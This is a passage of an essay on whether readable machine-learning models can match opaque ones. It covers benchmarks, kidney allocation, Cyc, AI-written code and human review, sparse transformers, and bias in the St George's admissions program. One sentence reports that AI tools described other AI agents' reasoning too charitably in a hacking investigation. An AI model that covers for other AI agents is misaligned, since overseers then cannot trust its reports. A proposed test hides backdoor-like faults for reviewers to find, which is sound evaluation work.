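A gain of 0.02 matters most when a hospital can tolerate few false alarms and has many patients. At the 5 percent cut-off, a screening program that sees 10,000 cancers a year would catch roughly 600 more. In a ward with ten high-risk patients a month, the gain would be fewer than one extra patient caught a month, and a nurse's mistake in using the score could easily cancel it. The benefit is also smaller when prediction is poor to begin with. Going from 0.70 to 0.72 raises the share caught at the 5 percent cut-off only from 18 to 21 percent.

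Real scores rarely follow perfect bell curves, and a model with the higher AUC can still be worse at the one cut-off a hospital uses. AUC also doesn't measure calibration, so doubling every predicted risk would leave a model's AUC unchanged.

### An additive model against four opaque ones

Wider benchmarks show differences of about this size. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compares four kinds of opaque model with simpler ones on 13 real datasets, eight of which have yes-or-no outcomes. The opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with one curve per feature and 0.883 for a plain weighted sum.

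Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's view. They took SHAP's explanations of each opaque model, averaged the contributions at each value of a feature to draw a curve, and summed the curves to make predictions. These rebuilt predictors scored 0.895, almost as high as the additive model. They argue that someone who uses an opaque model with explanations therefore keeps the extra accuracy and sees nearly everything the additive model would have shown.

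But the explanation leaves out what makes the opaque model more accurate. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when features are independent, one standard kind of explanatory curve gives the best additive summary of a model, and whatever it misses comes from interactions between features. On the real datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced only about 80 percent of the variation in the opaque models' outputs. If a combination of two drugs put a patient at high risk, the opaque model would predict her risk accurately, but the curves wouldn't show the combination. The additive model would be less accurate for her, but it would fully explain its own prediction. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their measure can't determine whether people could contest a decision.

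The comparison is also somewhat unfair to both sides. The additive model had no pair terms, and Selbæk and Hammer left out datasets made up mostly of yes-or-no columns, including one on credit, because such columns can't be used to distinguish between explanation methods. Hospital points scores consist largely of such columns. On the other hand, 0.917 is an average over four opaque models, so picking the best one for each dataset would give a better result.

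### Adding pairs, and predicting amounts

When EBMs include pair terms, the difference in accuracy on yes-or-no outcomes almost disappears. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) compares these EBMs with LightGBM, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. On 32 yes-or-no tasks, the EBMs had a mean AUC of 0.895 and LightGBM 0.894. LightGBM gave slightly better probabilities, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

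The EBMs did clearly worse on 35 *regression* tasks, in which a model predicts an amount, such as a price. Among three models, LightGBM ranked 1.49 on average and the EBM 2.71. Cheon and colleagues tuned LightGBM for each task but left the EBM on its default settings, so tuning the EBM might narrow the gap. Still, a court deciding whom to release has less reason to worry about losing accuracy than a tax office estimating house values.

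Accuracy also depends on which readable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, EBMs ranked first, followed by methods such as symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom. In classification, where the outcome is a category, EBMs had a slight lead, but the other methods overlapped so much that no stable order emerged. The benchmark included no opaque models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one. It does show that a study can exaggerate that loss by using linear regression to represent all readable models.

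It also found that an algorithm searching for the smallest accurate decision tree took about a hundred times as long as an ordinary tree-building method. The search algorithm's trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate.

### Leaderboards and foundation models

The top fifteen entries in the 2025 ranking of the *TabArena* benchmark were all opaque models. The benchmark's maintainers, who keep adding new models, chose its 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates. They rate models by *Elo*, a system borrowed from chess that depends on how often one model beats another. The top fifteen ratings ran from 1,569 down to 1,349, which means the first model would beat the fifteenth about 78 percent of the time.

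However, Elo doesn't measure the size of each win. On average, the best model for each dataset had 6.4 percent less error than the first-placed entry and 9.8 percent less than the fifteenth. The top four entries also combine many tuned versions of one model. Not every readable model can improve its ranking this way and stay readable, because additive models remain additive when averaged, but averaging several decision trees doesn't produce a tree that anyone can read.

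The newest competitors are *tabular foundation models*, such as TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. It reads the rows of a new table and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Its second version could handle up to 10,000 rows, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports results on TabArena datasets of up to 100,000. The competing methods it lists are boosted trees, neural networks, automatic ensembles and other foundation models, none of which are readable.

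Foundation models can also improve readable models. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fitted TabPFN to a table and hid different combinations of features to see which ones affected its predictions together. They then gave an EBM the four interactions that came up most often. On small regression datasets, this EBM had an average rank of 2.26 among six models, compared with 3.30 for XGBoost and 1.63 for TabPFN.

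All these tables had fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. Readable models have usually done well on tables this small because flexible models have too little data to learn from. TabPFN partly avoids that problem because it has already learned what tables tend to look like. This weakens the old advice to use a simple model on a small dataset, although average ranks don't show how much accuracy the EBM lost.

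### Kidneys that two readable models disagree about

An average may not show where the losses fall. Nearly 30 percent of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from dead donors are never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can skip ahead to place it sooner, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues trained models to predict whether anyone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers (*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, 2026).

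They assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping to the order when nobody would accept in time, and 0.5 to skipping ahead unnecessarily. If the chance that someone will accept in time is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping to the order and 0.5p for skipping ahead. These are equal when p is 2/3, so coordinators should skip ahead when p is lower.

The readable system combines a decision tree with 80 rules that an algorithm extracted from a random forest. Each part recommends an action only if its whole 99 percent confidence interval lies on one side of 2/3. If one part abstains, the system follows the other. If both abstain or they disagree, it passes the kidney to XGBoost, which stands in for a human expert. The results on 21,574 test kidneys were:

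| | Share of kidneys | Accuracy, readable system | Accuracy, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rules agree | 79.4% | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Only the tree recommends | 7.8% | 0.565 | 0.658 |
| Only the rules recommend | 6.4% | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| Passed to XGBoost | 6.5% | none | 0.704 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.802 | 0.815 |

The readable system's decisions cost 9.1 percent more overall, and about two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2 percent of kidneys on which only one part made a recommendation. The tree and the rules agreed on the large majority of kidneys, and using the readable system for these added almost no cost. If the system also passed the 14.2 percent to XGBoost, most of the extra cost would disappear, and people could still read the reasons for about four decisions in five.

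As at Johns Hopkins, switching from an existing score to a fitted readable model improved predictions more than switching from the readable model to an opaque one. A calibrated version of the standard kidney quality score was 0.076 less accurate than XGBoost, while the readable system was only about 0.013 less accurate. That smaller gap still amounts to about 280 kidneys in the test set. Of 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone to waste, XGBoost flagged 2,079 for faster placement and the readable system flagged 1,920. Patients might have received the 159 more that XGBoost flagged, though a flag doesn't guarantee that a patient would have accepted the kidney or that the transplant would have worked.

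### Why simple models often keep up

Randomness in outcomes limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose half of all defendants have a 70 percent chance of rearrest and the other half have a 30 percent chance. Even a model that used everyone's true chance would be right only 70 percent of the time, with an AUC of 0.70. If one feature separates the two groups, a one-line rule can do equally well, and no neural network can beat it without better information.

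The maximum accuracy of rearrest predictions seems to be low. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) tested COMPAS on defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, with its 137 features, was correct about 65 percent of the time. A linear model using only age and the number of previous convictions was correct about 67 percent of the time, and a more flexible model did no better. Rudin's three-rule model of rearrest is further evidence of this limit.

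Dressel and Farid also found that untrained people recruited online did about as well as COMPAS. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues showed, in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, that people predicted less accurately than the algorithms when they didn't learn after each guess whether it was right. This weakened the comparison with people, but not the finding that a model with two features could match one with 137.

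Much earlier studies found similar results. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) cite a study from the mid-2000s in which simple models often had over 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. They also cite results in credit scoring and heart disease prediction where simple and complex models performed similarly. They recommend starting with a simple model and moving to a complex one only if the gain is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

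A single strong feature also helps simple models. Billa and colleagues found that all their readable regression methods performed about equally well when one feature was closely correlated with the outcome. Once a model uses that feature, more flexibility adds little accuracy.

### When the gap grows

Simple models fall behind mainly because they miss interactions between features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compares several models of hourly bicycle rentals, which follow different daily patterns on working days and days off. With one curve per feature, an EBM had a typical error of 99.8 rentals. Adding terms for pairs of features cut this to 49.4, closing about 85 percent of the gap to the best opaque model, which reached 40.6. On datasets about income and diabetes, pair terms added at most 0.002 to the EBM's AUC, and neither opaque model beat it.

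Cheon and colleagues tested how much accuracy an EBM loses when more than two features act together. The EBM did no better than predicting the average for every case on artificial data in which the outcome was the product of five or six inputs. Real data are rarely so extreme, and on house prices near Seattle the EBM's typical error was $105,300, compared with $100,600 for LightGBM.

Cheon and colleagues propose a new kind of model that can learn such combinations and then split its predictions into curves, pair surfaces and a remainder. A person can read the curves and surfaces, which typically accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the model's predictions on the 35 regression tasks. Leaving out the remainder still raised the error by 4.1 percent on the median task and more than tripled it on four tasks.

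More data can also widen the gap. The pneumonia records had 46 features, which can form 15,180 groups of three. With a few hundred patients, many of those groups would seem important by chance, and an algorithm that used them would predict worse. With a few million, it could tell the real combinations from the accidental ones. A short points score is too short to include them, however many patients the hospital records. Billa and colleagues saw something similar with symbolic regression, which did well on small datasets but less well compared with other readable methods on larger ones. Its formulas stayed very short even when the data could support longer ones.

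### A comparison that both sides could accept

Rudin and her critics could settle much of this for a particular decision, such as which patients get a fall-prevention nurse. They would need to test the existing hand-written score, a refitted version, an EBM with pair terms and the best available opaque models, including a foundation model. All the learned models should get the same patients, features and tuning effort. Before the test, they should agree how large the readable models may be, perhaps by checking whether nurses can work out a prediction from them. Without that agreement, Rudin's side could win by calling a model with 4,000 terms readable, or her critics could win by comparing the opaque models with a checklist that nobody would choose.

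The test patients should come from a later year and from hospitals that supplied no training data, because some of an opaque model's lead may come from the habits of one hospital's staff. The results should include how many patients each model correctly and wrongly flags at the cut-off the ward uses, and whether the predicted risks match what happened. A trial that counted falls across wards would be better still.

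Both sides should also say beforehand how many missed patients would justify giving up readability, and make the test large enough to detect that difference. The Singapore fall model's test set had 163 patients who fell and 815 who didn't. With an AUC near 0.90, chance would typically shift the measured AUC by about 0.016 in a set this size. Testing all the models on the same patients removes some of this variation, but a hospital that cares about an AUC difference of 0.02 would want far more patients. Ten times as many would cut the typical shift to about 0.005.

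## Whether written logic can scale to images, language and general AI

The columns in those tables already had meaning. Somebody had chosen to record past falls or missed court dates, and a readable model only had to combine them. A photograph has no such columns. A small gray image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels on each side, is a list of 784 brightness values, and no single value reveals much about the digit. Moving a 7 two pixels to the right changes many of the values, but it is still a 7. Words cause a similar problem. A rule that treats "free" as a sign of spam will also flag an email that asks "are you free on Tuesday?"

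Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, use chess to explain the difficulty. A decision tree that estimates who is winning from the contents of each of the 64 squares may miss a queen if it reaches an answer before checking them all. With one extra feature, the total value of White's pieces minus the total value of Black's, even a very shallow tree does much better than chance.

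Chess players can supply features like that, but the knowledge bottleneck returns with pictures. *Search versus design*, an essay on how engineers come to trust what they build, points out that nobody knows how to design a program that tells cats from dogs, although an algorithm can learn to do it from pictures.

The essay also gives a good reason to want a written program. Suppose lives depend on sorting lists of whole numbers. A neural network might pass every test, but any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and the network could fail on longer lists or larger numbers. A programmer can read a sorting routine and see why it works on every list.

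### Forty years of Cyc

The most determined attempt to write down general knowledge by hand was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), his progress report, describes a person-century of work that had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements of common sense.

General rules save a lot of this writing. Among 10,000 kinds of animal there are about 50 million pairs, so it would be impractical to write a statement like "no mouse is a moose" for each one. One rule covers them all: two kinds have no members in common unless one is a kind of the other. Cyc could chain such rules into long arguments. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, consider this its great strength, because a person can check every step of an argument and the source of each piece of knowledge. MIT Technology Review's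 *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors would type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." The system was supposed to return suitable patients for a study, with its reasons for choosing them.

According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat expected people to write rules only until Cyc knew enough to start learning by reading and running its own experiments. It never started learning this way. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the project's total after forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. That is about 15,000 rules per person-year, compared with about 10,000 in 1995. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, but the rate should have risen far more if Cyc had begun to learn from books.

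Cyc was also a closed, commercial system, which *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests as a possible reason for its lukewarm reception elsewhere. Secrecy could explain why few outsiders built on Cyc, but not why Lenat's own staff never got it to learn by reading. Lenat and Marcus themselves concluded that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine Cyc's approach with language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text.

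### The Bitter Lesson

Many AI researchers would explain Cyc's failure with *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning. Sutton argues that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, then stops helping and eventually hinders progress. Programs built this way are overtaken by methods that can use ever more computing power.

Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, learned networks have replaced programs written to look for edges and cylinders.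 Sutton's explanation is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex," so people should write only the methods that discover this complexity.

This is strong evidence about performance on games, speech and images, but weaker evidence against written code. Sutton notes that learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. People wrote that program, and it won because it searched. The attempts that failed in his examples were attempts to write down what human experts know, at the speed humans write.

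### AI safety by pull request

In *Constructability* (2024), Segerie and Gédéon proposed using a language model to build another AI system out of ordinary program code. The model would add each feature or correction as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a reviewer can read line by line before accepting or rejecting it. People would then use the finished program instead of the language model. Such code is neither hand-written nor learned in the usual sense, because the language model writes the rules and need not fit them to data.

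Segerie and Gédéon expect four benefits. The system would be *transparent*, because its logic would be in separate pieces of plain code, and a reader could find the piece that sets its goals. It would be *editable*. If a program that scores résumés began to penalize signs that an applicant was a woman, a developer could find and delete the node responsible without retraining anything. The system would be *overseeable*, because language models could review the code and automatic tests could check each part separately. And it would be *version controllable*, because developers could see from the pull requests when and why each change was made.

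The résumé example works if the program uses the cue in only one place. If another node gives points for hobbies that mostly men list, deleting the first node leaves part of the bias, just as flattening the asthma curve left the effect of the inhaler curve in place. Still, a developer could search the code for other nodes that use hobbies, which she can't do with a network's weights.

They also deny that the Bitter Lesson counts against their method. They read it as showing that AI needs computing power and search, and their method would use plenty of both. This is a fair reply to half of Sutton's argument, because a language model that writes thousands of candidate functions and keeps the ones that pass a test is searching. But Sutton also warns against building in human concepts, and their plan depends on dividing each task into concepts that a human reviewer will recognize.

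### A flower recognizer and a chess engine

Segerie and Gédéon tried this on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into categories. They chose a category of mostly daisies and described a flower as a head, leaves and a stem, with the head made of petals and a central disk. They used software to cut each photograph into segments, then sorted the segments by hand because the AI models they tried were too unreliable. They then trained a tiny network to recognize each part.

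The networks for petals, disks, leaves and stems had 960 adjustable numbers each and were right about 90 percent of the time. A network with only 25 numbers combined petals and disks into a flower-head detector, which was right 85 percent of the time. Another network with 25 numbers combined the results into a final answer. On a test where half the pictures showed the flower, the whole system was right 76 percent of the time. An ordinary network of about 1,000 numbers, trained on the same task, was right 92 percent of the time.

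So the divided system made three times as many mistakes, and it wasn't smaller, since its parts add up to 3,890 numbers. More encouragingly, accuracy didn't noticeably fall when Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal network with another trained separately on slightly different data. Engineers expect to swap parts like this in a well-designed machine, but usually can't inside a neural network. However, every part that processed pixels was a small learned network, so the experiment tested whether recognizing a flower can be divided into named steps, but not whether anyone could write those steps as code.

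Their best evidence for plain code is Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human and used no deep learning before 2020. Volunteers proposed changes as pull requests, and an automatic system tested them. Between versions 1 and 10 its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528, enough that version 10 should take about 99 percent of the points against version 1. The program stayed at about 14,000 lines throughout, which shows that a written system can become superhuman and keep improving without growing too large to read.

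Chess suits this method unusually well, though. Its rules are exact, the whole board is visible, and developers can clearly test each change by playing the new version against the old one. No comparably short rule determines whether a photograph shows a daisy. Much of Stockfish's strength also comes from searching millions of positions, as Sutton would expect, and in 2020 its developers added a neural network to judge positions because it made the engine stronger.

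### What the name of a variable proves

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth raises an objection that applies even to short programs. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) considers a small diagram of causes in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The names in the diagram, which Wentworth calls labels, make it readable to people but don't affect what it computes. The calculations would be identical if random strings of letters replaced "rain" and "sprinkler", and the same diagram could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep.

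In his view, interpreting a system means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world. Naming a variable "tree" doesn't show that it responds to trees, and the same is true of naming a neuron in a network. The written program may even be worse, because the name makes readers think they understand it.

Poesia and Sampaio had a language model write features for telling land birds from water birds in photographs. One feature counts pixels near the center that are mostly green and fairly colorful, which are called "vegetation patches" in its description. It would count a green parrot as vegetation and miss a brown field. Wentworth is right that a name can mislead, but a reader can check the name of a short piece of code against what the code calculates, while she usually has to guess what a neuron detects from examples.

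That defense depends on the code being short and its inputs having a known meaning. A fall score is easy to defend because a nurse knows what "fell in the last three months" means. A program in which "petal" depends on 960 fitted numbers is harder to defend.

One reader who thought Wentworth's point true and important still objected to his title. If a neural network needs 5,000 unnamed numbers to solve a problem and another method needs five, the second is obviously more readable. But if the network needs a quadrillion and the alternative needs a trillion, nobody can read either, and the difference hardly matters. It seems right that writing the logic out makes a system more readable to the extent that it reduces the number of parts whose meaning nobody knows, and that the reduction has to leave few enough for a person to understand.

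### Complexity in the world

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, doubts that such a reduction is possible for general AI. 1a3orn argues that neural networks are hard to understand because of how much they must represent, not because they consist of giant matrices, or grids of numbers, as critics often complain. People can write about anything that exists, once existed or never could, so a system that predicts all human text must represent all of that. Any model that did this as well as GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would be hard to understand, whatever it was made of. 1a3orn adds that every generally intelligent system known so far, evolved or engineered, consists of huge numbers of simple connected units, and that among such systems a file of numbers is much easier to study than a brain.

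Segerie and Gédéon's proposal partly avoids this objection because they would build many specialized programs, such as one for washing dishes and another for walking the dog, rather than one that does everything. They also argue that human knowledge is finite. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for twenty years would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, those concepts would take 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's desktop operating system.

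An AI could write that much, but a reviewer who checked 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read it. A large team could share the work, but it would then be much like the engineers who maintained XCON's rules, with each member knowing one part and nobody having followed the whole.

To take images alone, suppose one system classifies pictures with 100 million weights, and another does it with 5 million lines of Python containing a million meaningless variable names. The program is easier to understand, but only slightly. Supporters of written code point out that it has definite steps, so a programmer can test parts separately, prove things about some of them and rewrite others more clearly. But rewriting a program can't remove the complexity it needs to recognize tens of thousands of kinds of object.

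The meaningless names are the least realistic part of the comparison, because language models readily write sensible names and a description for every function. But the reviewer then has to check whether a million names are accurate, which is Wentworth's objection on a larger scale.

### Programs that language models have written

Poesia and Sampaio tested how well AI-written code can perform on images, text and chess. In their best method, an algorithm grows a decision tree and repeatedly finds the branch with the most mistakes. The algorithm then prompts a language model to write new features, each a short Python function, that would separate the cases on that branch. If the branch mixes up 5s and 8s, the language model might write a function that counts the loose ends of the pen strokes, since a 5 has some and an 8 has few. GPT-5 mini wrote such a function in 30 lines, given only the names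 of the digits and no images. Poesia and Sampaio then trained a random forest of 500 trees on all the features.

| Task | Forest with AI-written features | Forest with raw input | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 96.9% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Clothing images, accuracy | 88.5% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the best chess move | 33.5% | 14.5% | 58.5% |

The hand-coded features helped a lot in chess, where people have many concepts that are easy to express in code. The forest learned from 200,000 positions, while a network trained on 50 million found the best move only 30.3 percent of the time and needed 500 million to reach 58.5 percent. But the forest gained almost nothing from more data, so the network's lead would keep growing as data increased.

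On images, the features barely improved on raw pixels, even though the datasets were very easy, each with small, gray images in ten categories. One likely reason, which Poesia and Sampaio identify, is that each of their features is built directly from the pixels, while a deep network builds complicated features out of simpler ones.

Text was more promising. The best forest told AI-written essays, stories and news from human ones with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98.8 out of 100. The best specialized detector scored 99.0. One feature measured the share of quotation marks that were curly. Human texts tended to have all curly marks or none, while AI-written texts often mixed curly and straight ones.

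People probably can't read these models. The largest used about 50,000 lines of code in addition to the 500 trees. Poesia and Sampaio found out which features mattered by using SHAP, a post hoc method that is also applied to opaque models. SHAP is more informative here because each feature comes with a description and code that someone can check. For one land bird that the model had mistaken for a water bird, two of the three most important features were described as detecting vegetation, so the model was relying on the background. But a person can understand only the parts of such a model, and can't work through a prediction.

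Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, kept their models much smaller. Their program, CLIPPER, shows a language model up to 100 examples and asks for one rule. It then tests the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight of

½ log(p/q)

where p is the total weight of the positive examples that the rule covers and q is the total weight of the negative ones. (A tiny correction prevents division by zero.) Suppose a rule for finding high earners covers positive examples with a total weight of 0.20 and negative ones with 0.05. Its weight is ½ log 4, or about 0.69. CLIPPER then halves the weight of each covered high earner and doubles the weight of each person the rule wrongly covered, so the next batch of examples contains more of its mistakes. To classify someone new, the finished model adds up the weights of the rules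 that match and a default weight, which usually favors the negative answer. It no longer needs the language model.

The typical rule set had about 5 to 14 rules. On tabular data, CLIPPER beat an older rule-learning algorithm when training data were scarce, but did equally well or slightly worse with 2,000 cases. On text, it did much better than the older algorithm. With 750 training examples of spam and product reviews, and both methods limited to checking which words appear, CLIPPER's error rate was 16.4 percent, compared with 26.0 percent for the older algorithm.

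Kumar and colleagues think CLIPPER outperforms other methods because its language model uses the meanings of words. To test this on tables, they replaced every column and category name with a meaningless code, and the average error rose from 22.7 to 23.8 percent. Names therefore help an AI write good rules, although Wentworth observes that they make no difference once the rules are running.

These results compare CLIPPER with other readable models, so they don't show how much accuracy a neural network would add. Sorting spam is also much simpler than holding a conversation. But small written rules of this kind already have uses. Kumar and colleagues mention that METR, a research organization, investigated a hacking incident involving AI agents. The investigators worked with AI to write simple text-matching rules for classifying the agents' messages, rather than asking AI to classify them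 directly, because they had found that it tended to describe other agents' reasoning too charitably.

### Who reads the code

Segerie and Gédéon made their proposal a month after the release of Devin, an early automated software engineer. Their plan depended on AI becoming good enough at coding, and it has. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The plan now depends more on whether people can inspect code as fast as AI produces it.

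He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
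|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterward, and the number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number without one quadrupled.

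The code doesn't seem to have become less reliable, since developers undid changes no more often than before and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. That may be good enough for a company that wants working software, but it is less reassuring for constructability, which is supposed to let people notice a harmful rule before it goes into use. A résumé scorer that marks women down can run without errors, so no failure would prompt developers to undo the change that caused the bias.

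Reviewers also use AI to understand the code they review, as 79 percent of developers did in a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). A reviewer who relies on an AI summary is reading an opaque model's post hoc explanation, though she can check it against the code. In the survey, 89 percent checked whether AI comments on the code were valid.

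The company was changing business software as quickly as it could, but a hospital or court that wanted a readable model could insist on slow, careful review and accept fewer changes. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read Stockfish's 14,000 lines in about two weeks and the 50,000 lines of chess features in about six. Reviewing 50,000 lines is expensive but quite possible, whereas 5 million lines would take one person more than twelve years.

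### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to keep the neural network but train it to be easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had just a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part, called the *circuit* for that task, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary network that predicted equally well.

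One task is to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. In the sparse network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The complete circuit has nine connections.

Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of another circuit by using it to predict a mistake. The circuit computes how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the network close too few brackets. The network did make this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability.

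This work also addresses Wentworth's objection, because Gao and colleagues started with unnamed neurons and worked out what each one responded to. When they checked those meanings against the rest of the training data, only some of the neurons kept exactly the same meaning throughout. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks.

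It also shows that 1a3orn's argument is too strong in one respect. Both kinds of network learned from the same Python code and predicted it equally well, yet one kind had much simpler circuits. Some of the complexity therefore comes from how people train networks, and the rest comes from the world.

A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable ordinary one. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think this method is unlikely ever to produce a leading model. Each of the three circuits they explained in detail took a researcher about a day, even though they had picked ones that looked simple.

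The AI company Goodfire has the less demanding goal of controlling what an ordinary network learns without making all of it readable. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on math solutions written in the style of a pirate. Normally the model would get better at math and also start talking like a pirate. Goodfire would use interpretability tools to see which parts of the network each example is about to change, and then let it learn only the math. Blocking the pirate-related changes fails because the network learns them another way, but the company says other algorithms work. It presents this as a middle way between accepting whatever a network learns and writing the program by hand. The model would still be opaque, though its developers would know more about how it came to behave as it does.

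### A test that would settle the matter

Segerie and Gédéon think the dispute depends on whether plain code, perhaps with a few small networks, could ever beat AlphaZero at Go or GPT-2 at language. AlphaZero is a game-playing network from 2017, and GPT-2 is a language model from 2019 that is very weak by current standards. A program that beat either would refute the usual interpretation of the Bitter Lesson. But people might still not be able to understand the program, so a decisive test has to measure both its accuracy and how well people can understand it.

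Suppose two teams each build a system to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 standard categories, using the same pictures and the same amount of computation. One team has the best available AI write a program, and the other trains a neural network. The comparison needs a limit on how many fitted numbers the program may contain. Otherwise the first team could copy a network's weights into a large Python file and submit it as ordinary code.

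An independent group then hides faults in some copies of each system, such as a rule that labels as a cat any picture with a small yellow square in one corner. Reviewers get a fixed number of hours to find the faults, and some get clean copies, so they can't succeed by reporting a fault every time. Reviewers of the network may use any interpretability tool and run as many test pictures as they like. Some reviewers of the program get a version with misleading variable names, to test how much they rely on names instead of the code itself.

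The teams should repeat this with programs of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 lines. Segerie and Gédéon would be right if some program came within a point or two of the network's accuracy and its reviewers still found clearly more of the faults than the network's reviewers did. If programs became that accurate only at sizes where their reviewers did no better than the network's, 1a3orn's prediction about text would hold for images too.

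## Whether reading the logic reveals bias

Reviewers in a test like that would know that someone had hidden faults for them to find. The people who run a real model get no such warning, and a biased rule can pass for an ordinary one for years. Three well-documented cases differ in where the bias lay and in what brought it to light:

| | Where the bias lay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| St George's, a hand-written admissions program | Penalties for women and for people with non-European names | A lecturer had one applicant scored twice, with sex and ethnicity changed |
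| Rotterdam, a learned welfare-fraud model | Features such as language skills, and training data with very few young people | Journalists ran the model on altered copies of its training data |
| An American health-risk model, also learned | The label, which was cost instead of illness | Researchers compared patients' scores with their medical records |

The first kind of bias should be the easiest to find by reading, because the penalties were written into the program, but they still affected four years of applicants.

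### Two penalties at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written applications and made offers to about 70 percent of those it interviewed, so the first screening decided the outcome for most applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program in the 1970s to make this screening quicker and more consistent. In 1979 the program and the human assessors scored the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 the program did all of the first screening.

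The application form did not ask about race, so the program used each applicant's surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse. A non-European name could add 15 points, and being female added three on average. In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw on a screen that an applicant entered as male and Caucasian scored 19. When the operator changed the entries to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37, an increase equal to the two penalties combined. That was enough to lose the applicant an interview.

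Later accounts disagree about whether Franglen wrote this logic or the computer learned it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes old admission files as training data from which the program learned which characteristics were associated with admission. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, quote the official investigation, which found that Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match them. Franglen himself added the negative weights for women and non-Caucasians.

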